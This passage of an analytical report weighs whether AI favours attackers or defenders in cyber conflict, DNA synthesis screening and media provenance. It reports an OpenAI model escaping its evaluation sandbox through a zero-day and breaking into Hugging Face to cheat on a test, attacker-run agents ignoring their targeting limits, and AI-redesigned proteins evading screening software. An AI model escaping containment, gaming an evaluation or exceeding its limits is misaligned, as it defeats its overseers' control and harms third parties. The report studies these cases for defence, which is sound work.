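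The attacker took less than four hours to go from an empty workspace to the first break-in. When the main campaign began the next morning, the agents entered 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2 they had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organizations that GreyNoise could name and others it could not. GreyNoise told the trade publication SC Media that people had stepped in only a handful of times, and a second security company, Blackpoint, observed the same campaign (SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*).

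The victims of the WannaCry worm had 59 days to install a patch, while PaperCut's customers had four. A PaperCut customer that took 43 days, the median Verizon reported, would have been more than five weeks late.

The damage narrowed at each stage after the break-in:

| Stage reached | Victims | Share of all break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the print server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
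| Took more sensitive secrets from the system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

GreyNoise cautions that the attacker did not follow up on every break-in, so inner defenses did not necessarily stop the 97 percent of attacks that fell short of full control. The first hour gives a better idea of what happens when the attacker does follow up. Of the 78 organizations the agents entered in that hour, they took full control of 8, or about 10 percent. At that rate they would have controlled about 40 of the 395 named organizations instead of 12. The attacker's inattention may therefore explain much of the gap between entry and control.

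Even so, about nine in ten of those early victims did not lose their whole network. That is the main argument for layered defense, which assumes that some attackers will get past any single barrier. An organization can halve its risk of losing the whole network by halving either the chance of a break-in or the chance that a break-in leads to full control. The second option is valuable because it also works against zero-days. Some of the organizations that lost control had not installed patches dating from 2021, and others had given the print server far more power over the network than printing requires. In at least one case, a firewall stopped the agents outright.

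When the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes. Stolen passwords are harmful even if the attacker doesn't have full control. GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker meant to use the access or sell it, but earlier break-ins through PaperCut have ended in extortion.

### Who becomes worth attacking

Of the 440 PaperCut victims, 204 were in education. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base, not to any interest in schools. The agents attacked whatever systems were open to attack, and many victims were organizations that a skilled human attacker might have ignored.

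Murphy and Stone (2025) predicted this kind of change in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They call organizations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge", and argue that such organizations have survived mainly because attackers were scarce. Each attack needed skilled people at many steps. People with those skills could often earn a good living legally, and some feared arrest. There were far more vulnerable companies than attackers could get to.

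To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose an attack on a small clinic has a one-in-ten chance of earning $20,000. It is worth $2,000 on average, so a gang that has to pay $5,000 for skilled labor will leave the clinic alone. The price of labor protects the clinic, probably without its staff realizing it. If AI agents can do the work for $100, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,900, although nothing about the clinic has changed.

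Murphy and Stone cite British survey figures suggesting that many firms are in this position. Only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Even a firm that followed the two-week policy could have been ten days too late to stop the PaperCut attacks. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to invest in defense only after suffering serious losses, as most defenders in the historical cases did.

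Large technology companies can use the same AI models to search and repair their own code. They also have more records of normal activity on their networks, which makes it easier for software to detect abnormal activity. AI could therefore widen the gap between these companies and hospitals, even if it makes both somewhat better at defense.

Small organizations can avoid part of this problem by having a larger one run their software and install the patches, as BeyondTrust's cloud customers did. This works less well for a hospital with old medical devices or custom programs written years ago, because no outside provider maintains those. A provider can also send a faulty update to every customer at once.

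### What hurried patching costs

On November 17, 2026, a classified internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed, and disruption continued into the next day. The agency attributed the failure to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and that some systems had not come back up as expected. A source confirmed this to Matishak (*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026).

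The link to AI is less certain. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that AI had recently helped find sweeping flaws in PHP, which led to urgent calls for updates. But Matishak writes that it is still unknown whether AI or a person found the flaw that prompted the NSA's maintenance.

The NSA's failure came at the end of a bad week for computer systems, and people understandably looked for a common cause. The explanations that the organizations gave differ:

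| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft email and office services | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| November 13 | The aviation authority's network, which grounded US flights for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's music service and app store | An internal update |
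| November 17 | The NSA's classified network | Maintenance, which Clayton identified as patching PHP |

Officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any connection between the failures, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio called "completely unrelated" (ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026)). Only Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, disagreed, saying that someone in the technology industry had told him AI was to blame. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and Tangermann (2026), in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*, notes that the aviation authority also denied that AI was to blame. Mullin's claim is weak evidence against these denials because it is secondhand and its source is unnamed.

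Officials tied only one of the five failures to security patching. Senator Mark Warner argued more broadly that AI now finds flaws in so many systems that their owners feel pressure to patch "often all at once", which strains systems not built for such rapid change. He did not say that this had caused any particular outage. His explanation is plausible, and the NSA case is an example if AI did find the flaw, but we can't tell from one case how common the problem is.

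The risk of an outage still affects how fast a hospital should patch. Suppose that one hurried patch in 500 takes an important system down for a day. A hospital that rushes in 1,000 patches a year should expect two such days. That risk is worth taking to close flaws that attackers are already using, but not to rush fixes for the rest, since Rapid7 found confirmed attacks on fewer than one severe flaw in a hundred. If AI agents let attackers use a much larger share of flaws, a hospital could no longer wait to see which ones attackers use.

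### Noticing an intruder

A defender who cannot patch in time can still try to detect the attack. The median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's data fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, although it was slightly lower in 2023 and 2024. Better monitoring probably explains part of the long decline. In 2025, 52 percent of victims first found the evidence themselves, up from 43 percent the year before. But the median time also falls when more attackers are extortionists, because victims learn of the break-in from the ransom note. For spies, who want to stay hidden, the median in 2025 was 122 days.

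Attackers have sped up much more than that. Some gangs specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to a second gang, which steals data or locks the computers. The median time before the second gang took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Organizations that found intruders themselves took about nine days, dozens of times as long as it could take an attacker to seize a PaperCut victim's network.

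At three in the morning, no human team can reliably read an alert, understand it and disconnect a server within five minutes, but software can if its owner trusts it to act alone. Much therefore depends on whether AI's ability to recognize intruders improves faster than its ability to hide them.

### Four views of the balance

Experts disagree about whom AI will help in cyber conflict, partly because they start from different premises. The National Academies expect attackers to gain first and defenders later. They reason that AI can easily speed up much of an attacker's work, such as scouting a target and finding a flaw. A defender's work is harder to speed up, because several teams have to check an alert, agree on a response and install a patch without breaking anything. Defenders' later gains depend on sustained investment and coordination. The patching figures and the NSA outage support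 the forecast that attackers will gain first.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, concludes that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warns that rising computing costs could reverse this. Older security tools were cheap to run. If the best AI needs a lot of computing for each search, a defender cannot afford to search everywhere, but an attacker can still search a few promising places. At a hypothetical $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would need $5 million to check them all, while an attacker could try ten for $10,000.

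That argument is strongest for systems that only one organization has, such as its own network settings and in-house programs. It is weaker for shared software, because one search for flaws in a widely used program can protect all of its users. CNAS also argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, which applies to both kinds of system. A hospital cannot let an agent shut down the wrong machine, while an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can use an agent that fails on most of its targets.

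Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who wrote *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that the question has a single answer. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense and 48 more claims about its general character, then assessed how AI would affect each. One argument for defense, for example, is that defenders decide how to build their networks, and one for offense is that attackers decide when to strike. He finds that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and a list of arguments doesn't show how much each one matters. But it helps explain why careful people disagree, since forecasts based on different arguments can easily contradict each other.

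Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech who wrote the *International Security* article on deception and detection, is the most optimistic of the four. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer 2026), he argues that attackers mainly have to deceive and defenders mainly have to detect, and that AI models are good at detection but poor at deception, so AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective. In 2025 a Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude to automate most of an attack on about 30 organizations but succeeded against only a few. Activists later used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but a month earlier another group had taken more than 15 times as much without AI.

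The distinction between efficiency and effectiveness may reassure a ministry with a capable security team, but it should not reassure a school. An attacker who fails against 97 percent of targets can still do great harm by trying thousands of them, and Maschmeyer himself expects small organizations to suffer most. The PaperCut campaign fits his account quite well. It was extremely efficient, but it went deep in only a few places and its agents were hard to control. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including South Africa and Brazil, but they broke into nine South African servers and five Brazilian ones.

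Maschmeyer also says his forecast holds only if both sides keep adopting AI, defenders patch the flaws it finds, and AI does not become fundamentally different from today's language models. Verizon's figures suggest that most organizations do not meet the patching condition.

### Two tests of AI defense

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to measure directly whether AI is better at attack or defense. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes on a commercial training site. In each match, two teams were given one vulnerable computer each, identical to the other's. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's computer and another to defend its own, which gave 46 attempts at each task across all the matches.

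The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of attempts, while the attacking agents broke in 28.3 percent of the time. The defenders' lead depends on an easy standard, since they had to patch only one flaw. Their success rate fell to 23.9 percent when the researchers also required them to keep their services running throughout, and to 15.2 percent when no attacker could get in either. Neither of these rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent, though with only 46 attempts a real difference could easily go undetected.

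Successful attacks decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. The team that kept its services running better won the other eight, so the National Academies' concern about careful repair applied even in a 15-minute game. Like real defenders, the defenders had full access to their machines from the start, but they did not have to protect patients, work with old equipment or consult colleagues. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the spring of 2025. Newer models are much better at both tasks, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the result still depends on how success is defined.

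The second test was an accident. In 2026 an OpenAI model found a zero-day in the closed environment where it was being evaluated, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer writes that Hugging Face detected the intruder "almost instantly" with the help of its own AI agents. He takes this as support for his theory, because the model had tried so many things at once that it was bound to attract attention.

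The case only partly supports Maschmeyer. He also reports that the model carried out 17,600 actions over four days, so either detection was slower than he suggests or it did not stop the intruder right away. The model was trying to pass a test, and nothing in his account suggests it was trying to stay hidden. A model that an attacker had trained or instructed to be stealthy might be much quieter. The zero-day also counts against his view that AI models lack the creativity for difficult attacks. The case does show that a well-equipped defender can use AI to spot a noisy intruder that no person is directing.

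Maschmeyer also suggests that, because AI agents are fairly easy to fool, defenders could plant false systems and misleading text to waste an intruding agent's time or lead it into a trap. A decoy would work without any means of identifying intruders, since nobody else has a reason to touch it. Attackers will presumably train their agents to be more suspicious, so nobody knows how long such tricks would keep working.

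Safeguards against the misuse of AI also hindered Hugging Face, though not its intruder. They blocked its staff from using Anthropic's models to help analyze the attack, so the staff switched to Chinese open-weight models. An AI company can switch in the middle of an emergency because it has people who run such models every day. Most hospitals have no such staff and would have had to carry on without the help.

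## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the company produces the material. This check comes earlier than a hospital's search for an intruder, which usually starts after a break-in.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides. Their order, or sequence, carries the instructions for making proteins, which carry out most of the functions of living cells. Many viruses use RNA, a similar molecule, instead of DNA. Biologists once had to take a gene from an organism, but now they can send a sequence to a company and receive the molecule by mail. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week. A screening check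 that took several days would therefore delay orders seriously.

### Why orders are a good place to look

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the fullest case for focusing on DNA orders. Its authors and their research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged all of them less promising. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, so one would expect them to favor screening, but their reasons are easy to follow.

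Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. An order for DNA also shows the seller who the customer is and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes doesn't show what they will be used for. Only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, because long pieces with few errors are hard to produce. A government can keep track of these companies much more easily than it can keep track of everyone who owns laboratory equipment.

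Refusing an order can also stop an attempt before anyone is hurt, because the recipient would still need skill and time to turn the material into something dangerous. But nearly all customers are legitimate, and many use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, so almost every delay from screening affects legitimate work.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, finds that AI has so far helped more with planning than with laboratory work. In one trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that modeled parts of building a virus. Those who could use AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better overall, though IFP notes that they did better on 16 of the 17 tasks. Today's models are considerably better, so laboratory work is probably less of a barrier now than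 the trial suggests. In a study of purely digital tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Ordering DNA comes between the digital work and the laboratory work, when a design becomes a physical molecule.

### How a company screens an order

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and flags the order if the match is close enough. According to the review *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because the two comparisons reveal different kinds of similarity.

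Someone has to decide which sequences belong in the database. The US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins has only 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) notes that government lists are not organized by sequence. Listing a virus doesn't determine which of its genes the software should flag, because some may closely resemble genes in harmless relatives. A consortium of suppliers, software makers and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and IFP hopes governments will adopt the result as a standard.

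The company also checks whether the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible reason for the order. A specialist then reviews the doubtful cases. For example, the specialist might quickly approve an order for a toxin gene from a laboratory that has published research on antidotes for years. If a new company that nobody can find any record of ordered the same gene, the specialist might ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report the company to the authorities.

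Checking customers costs more than comparing sequences, because staff have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. So AI helps people check credentials as well as forge them. But a search of public records will not expose a genuine scientist with bad intentions, and Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification altogether.

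### False alarms and misses

Screening can fail by flagging a harmless order (a false alarm) or by letting a dangerous one through (a miss). Making the software more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. A company receives 100,000 orders a year, five of which are dangerous, and a specialist needs half an hour to review each flagged order.

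| Invented example | Less sensitive software | More sensitive software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless orders flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless orders flagged | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Dangerous orders flagged | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Review time per year | about 500 hours | about 2,500 hours |

Reviewing the orders flagged by the less sensitive software takes one specialist about three months. The more sensitive software catches one more dangerous order, but reviewing its flagged orders takes more than one full-time employee. Even with the less sensitive software, only about one flagged order in 250 is dangerous, because dangerous orders are rare. A specialist who has approved 249 harmless orders in a row may well approve a dangerous one too.

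False alarms affect security as well as convenience, because a small company that cannot afford to review them may make its screening less sensitive or stop screening.

### A test with redesigned proteins

Comparing sequences works only if a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft set out to test whether screening software would recognize the rewritten sequences. They and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*.

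The team redesigned known proteins of concern and ran the new sequences through screening software, eventually testing four tools. In early work with two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, the redesigned sequences got past the existing filters. The researchers treated this like a zero-day vulnerability in software, keeping the details within a small group while the toolmakers prepared updates. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

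The 97 percent figure measures how well the software recognizes computer designs. Nobody made the redesigned proteins of concern in a laboratory, so some of the designs that the software missed might not work. To learn more without making anything dangerous, researchers later made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) take the results as evidence that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work and look different enough to escape the updated software.

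That is reassuring, but harmless proteins are only a substitute for dangerous ones, and according to IFP, the design tools in the *Science* study date from around 2023. The study is better evidence that toolmakers can respond quickly than that they have solved the problem. The update also helps only at suppliers that screen orders and have installed it.

### Shorter pieces and unfamiliar proteins

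In the 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues tested the four updated tools on fragments, since a short piece of DNA gives software less to compare. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 pieces of various lengths and did the same with 1,036 harmless controls. Without further changes, two of the tools reliably recognized pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. A third missed too many pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

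The researchers scored each tool from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every verdict correct). At 50 nucleotides, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. At least three of the four tools had already flagged each redesigned protein in the test at full length, so the results don't show how the tools handle fragments of proteins they had missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening software or synthetic DNA. They acknowledge that their tools would fail if AI could design working proteins that barely resemble known ones, which they think current design tools mostly cannot do.

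*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) describes a system that aims to screen unfamiliar proteins. It combines a sequence comparison, the judgments of five language models that read a description of the protein, and a measure of how closely that description resembles those of known toxins. Hasan tested the system on ten groups of toxins, each time leaving the group out of the system's reference material. The system missed none of the toxins and raised no false alarms in nine of the groups. In the other, it flagged one of 20 harmless proteins.

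These rates are uncertain because each group contained only 5 to 29 toxins. At the 95 percent confidence level, zero misses out of 29 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent, and zero out of 5 with a rate of about 45 percent. Hasan's own guarantee only caps the expected miss rate at between 24 and 49 percent, depending on the group. The sample also differed from real orders, because a third of its proteins were toxins, whereas dangerous orders are very rare, and because its descriptions came from a public database, which is more reliable than what customers write on their orders.

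Other researchers want software to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. It proposes starting with toxins, which are simpler than whole pathogens. If this worked, screening would be closer to true verification, in which better AI helps the defender. But Wittmann and colleagues report that no such system is ready for use, and they do not know whether a 50-nucleotide piece contains enough information to predict its function.

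Biologists have become better at assembling long sequences from short pieces, and AI agents have outscored the median expert in a digital test that included evading screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) conclude that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own and that many current screening procedures may need further updates. All three work at Sentinel Bio, so they are conceding a weakness in their own program. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

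### Which suppliers screen

Accuracy is the share of screened dangerous orders that a system catches, and coverage is the share of suppliers that have such a system.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with members in the United States, Europe, Britain and China, introduced voluntary screening in 2009. No reliable public count exists of how many suppliers worldwide now screen well. IFP says that coverage has not reached a critical mass and that several studies, most of them unpublished, found suppliers shipping worrying sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed the methods of the one public study. IFP also had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to its shared office, and nobody asked any questions.

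About a third of the suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. Up to five times as many manufacturers make short pieces of DNA, so screening those orders will be harder.

IFP proposes that 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. It worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model in which the first increases in coverage achieve almost nothing, but security improves rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. A simpler version shows why. In it, a buyer picks suppliers at random, and suppliers who screen always catch the order. Each time an order is caught, there is an even chance that the police stop the buyer for good. Otherwise the buyer tries again.

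With coverage c, the chance that the buyer eventually gets the material is (1 − c) / (1 − c/2). Raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent reduces that chance from 95 to 89 percent, while raising coverage from 80 to 90 percent reduces it from 33 to 18 percent. If suppliers refuse orders but nobody follows up, the buyer eventually succeeds at any coverage below 100 percent, so reporting matters as much as refusing.

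IFP's argument also relies on deterrence. It compares screening to a hidden tracking device that American drivers began installing in the 1980s. Fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, but thefts fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because car thieves steal repeatedly and can choose an easier crime, whereas a person determined to start a pandemic might accept a high risk of arrest.

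IFP warns against publishing a list of DNA suppliers that screen orders, because the list would also show which ones do not. The United States has decided to publish one anyway, since researchers need to know where they are allowed to buy.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the individual orders. IFP says few laboratories have one so far, but it expects the machines to spread and to make longer sequences. It argues that manufacturers can build in screening, even for machines with no internet connection, and that doing so now will be far easier than altering thousands of machines later. As of November 2026, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working on the problem full-time.

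The new US policy requires benchtop machines to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by *Science*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

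### Which rules are binding

For most of the past two decades, screening was voluntary. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened, but suppliers only had to say that they did. IFP reports that independent tests later found that some of them screened poorly.

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards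 and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will set standards and test the screening systems. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The requirements take full effect only in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) advises research institutions to prepare before the purchasing deadlines. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could revise it. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that funding for NIST's work was uncertain, but he considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

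The table shows the position elsewhere as of mid-2026 and the US position as of December.

| Place | Measure | Legal status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Issued, with requirements phasing in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills in Congress | Nobody yet |
| European Union | Screening provisions in the Biotech Act | Proposal | Nobody yet |
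| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, with mandatory screening a stated priority | Guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| China | Steps by leading suppliers | Voluntary, with no general screening mandate that IFP identifies | Nobody |

The European entries draw on IFP and *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026), which lists guidance and legislation in several countries. New Zealand has also introduced a bill. IFP wrote in June that no government had yet put a screening mandate into effect, so the American policy is a real change despite its narrow scope.

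The policy may also influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool under the earlier framework because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the US market to spread screening, perhaps faster than diplomacy would. This works only with suppliers that want grant-funded customers. A company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening, because the public gets most of the benefit.

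Screening exists, but suppliers have not deployed it widely enough to meet the working test for staying ahead. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so harm has not risen. But that could be luck, as with the unpatched hospital that nobody happened to attack.

### What screening cannot stop

Someone who already has a live pathogen does not need to order its genome. Gronvall points out that scientists can also alter DNA in many ways without having a company make it from scratch, and describes screening as one of several tools. IFP considers controlling live pathogens about as important as controlling synthetic DNA. It also wants safeguards at contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers.

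Screening would do little against a government that makes its own DNA. It is most useful against individuals and small groups who depend on commercial suppliers, and these people also gain the most from AI advice. It does not protect against natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents, which can kill as many people as an attack.

### Whether biology favors attackers

In August 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, identified five broad differences between biological attack and defense. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes them:

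| Difference | Whom it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | A pathogen multiplies by itself, while people have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine |
| Cost | Attackers | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and defending against it costs billions |
| Range of threats | Attackers | An attacker picks one pathogen, but defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and their variants |
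| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defense can be a catastrophe |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders | Governments and companies have more money and can work openly |

RAND concludes that attackers have a distinct advantage, and that the defenders' one advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI spreads expertise. *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) adds that a treatment is harder to design than a threat. A treatment has to hit its target, be safe for patients and be practical to manufacture in quantity, and companies keep much of the relevant data private.

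The advantage in speed is the hardest to dispute, because it comes from biology. The advantage in cost is less clear. The comparison is between one attacker's materials and a whole society's defenses, and it leaves out the attacker's need for skilled people, secrecy and luck. Defenders can also afford to spend far more, since they have far more at stake. A count of four to one doesn't show how much each difference matters. The lack of attacks with synthetic DNA also suggests that capable people who want to cause a pandemic are rare, though this is less reassuring if AI makes more people capable.

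Screening most directly reduces attackers' tolerance for failure. If suppliers report suspicious orders, a failed attempt can alert the police, so attackers can no longer keep trying without risk. Screening also preserves part of the defenders' advantage in access to tools, but it does not slow a pathogen that somebody has already released.

Feldman and Feldman argue that the United States should therefore rely mainly on its response, and be able to design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks. They say that suppliers cannot judge unfamiliar proteins. This is still true of entirely new proteins, but the updated tools have done better against redesigned ones than this claim suggests. IFP replies that developing and distributing countermeasures will take years even with AI. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two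 years for adequate coverage. On that view, screening provides time to build the other defenses.

Small changes in the speed of an outbreak, or of the response to it, have large effects because infections compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that infections start with one person and double every five days, and that a vaccine takes effect after 100 days. By then there have been 20 doublings, or about a million infections. If earlier detection brings the vaccine forward by 15 days, there are only 17 doublings, or about 130,000 infections. If cleaner indoor air instead slows the doubling time to ten days, there are about 1,000 infections after the full 100 days. Real outbreaks grow less regularly, and this example is not evidence that cleaner air would halve the growth rate.

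Cleaner air also reduces the advantage attackers get from choosing the pathogen. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, while filters and disinfection work against many airborne pathogens, including unidentified ones. Building owners can install this equipment in advance, and it would reduce ordinary colds and flu even if no attack came. It helps much less with diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, and equipping a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take years.

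*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one part of prevention, alongside detection, tracing an attack to its source, emergency response and resilience. In an essay quoted by The Course Correct, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that attack and defense are currently asymmetric in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. AI may speed up vaccine design considerably, but factories, clinical trials and ventilation systems will probably improve more slowly, and an attacker does not have to wait for them.

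## Showing where images, audio and video came from

Unlike a DNA supplier reading a sequence, someone watching a video of a flood can't learn the important fact, whether the flood happened, from the file alone. Three defenses can help, each by providing different information. A signed provenance record shows who vouches for a file. A watermark shows whether the file came from a generator whose maker participates in the watermarking scheme. A detector provides a guess, based on the file's appearance, about whether it is synthetic.

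| Defense | Who has to act beforehand | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Whoever films, edits or publishes the file | The signer vouched for exactly this file | Very little, since most genuine files have no record |
| Watermark | The maker of the generator | That generator probably made or altered the file | Nothing about any other generator |
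| Detector | Nobody | The file resembles known fakes | The file does not resemble known fakes |

### Signing and checking a record

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records, called Content Credentials, depend on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single pixel changes the string. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't produce a new one.

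Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera records some statements, called assertions, such as its model and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the image and adds it to the assertions, which ties the record to this exact picture.
3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches a certificate, in which a trusted organization confirms whose key it is.
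5. An outside service, called a time-stamp authority, can add its own signature with the date.
6. The camera stores all of this in the picture file as a unit called a manifest.

If the newspaper crops the picture, the hash no longer matches, so its editing software makes a second manifest that records the crop and lists the original picture as an ingredient. C2PA recommends making a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when somebody creates a picture or exports it from an editing program, because signing takes work and a shorter chain is easier to check.

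Trust in a record rests on the identity of the signer, according to the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*. A reader's software goes through a fixed series of checks, which C2PA lists in this order:

1. Find the newest manifest and its claim.
2. Confirm the signature on the claim.
3. Confirm the time-stamp.
4. Find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
5. Compare each assertion with its hash in the claim.
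6. Repeat the process for any ingredients.
7. Compute the hash of the picture and compare it with the one in the record.

Certificates expire, but the time-stamp shows that the newspaper signed the picture while its certificate was still valid. The software also needs a way to check which certificates to trust, because a forger could issue one in the BBC's name. C2PA (2025) describes separate lists of trusted signers and trusted time-stamp authorities, and a program that tests whether products follow the rules.

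If a picture passes every check, its record was signed with a trusted key and nobody has changed the picture since. The checks don't establish whether the scene was real. A photographer who staged a flood would get a signature as valid as one who photographed a real flood.

### A signed picture that nobody took

In late August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, as part of a service aimed mainly at media organizations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, found that the camera could sign a picture that it should not have signed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw on September 4 and noted that Nikon still described the function as a beta, or trial version.

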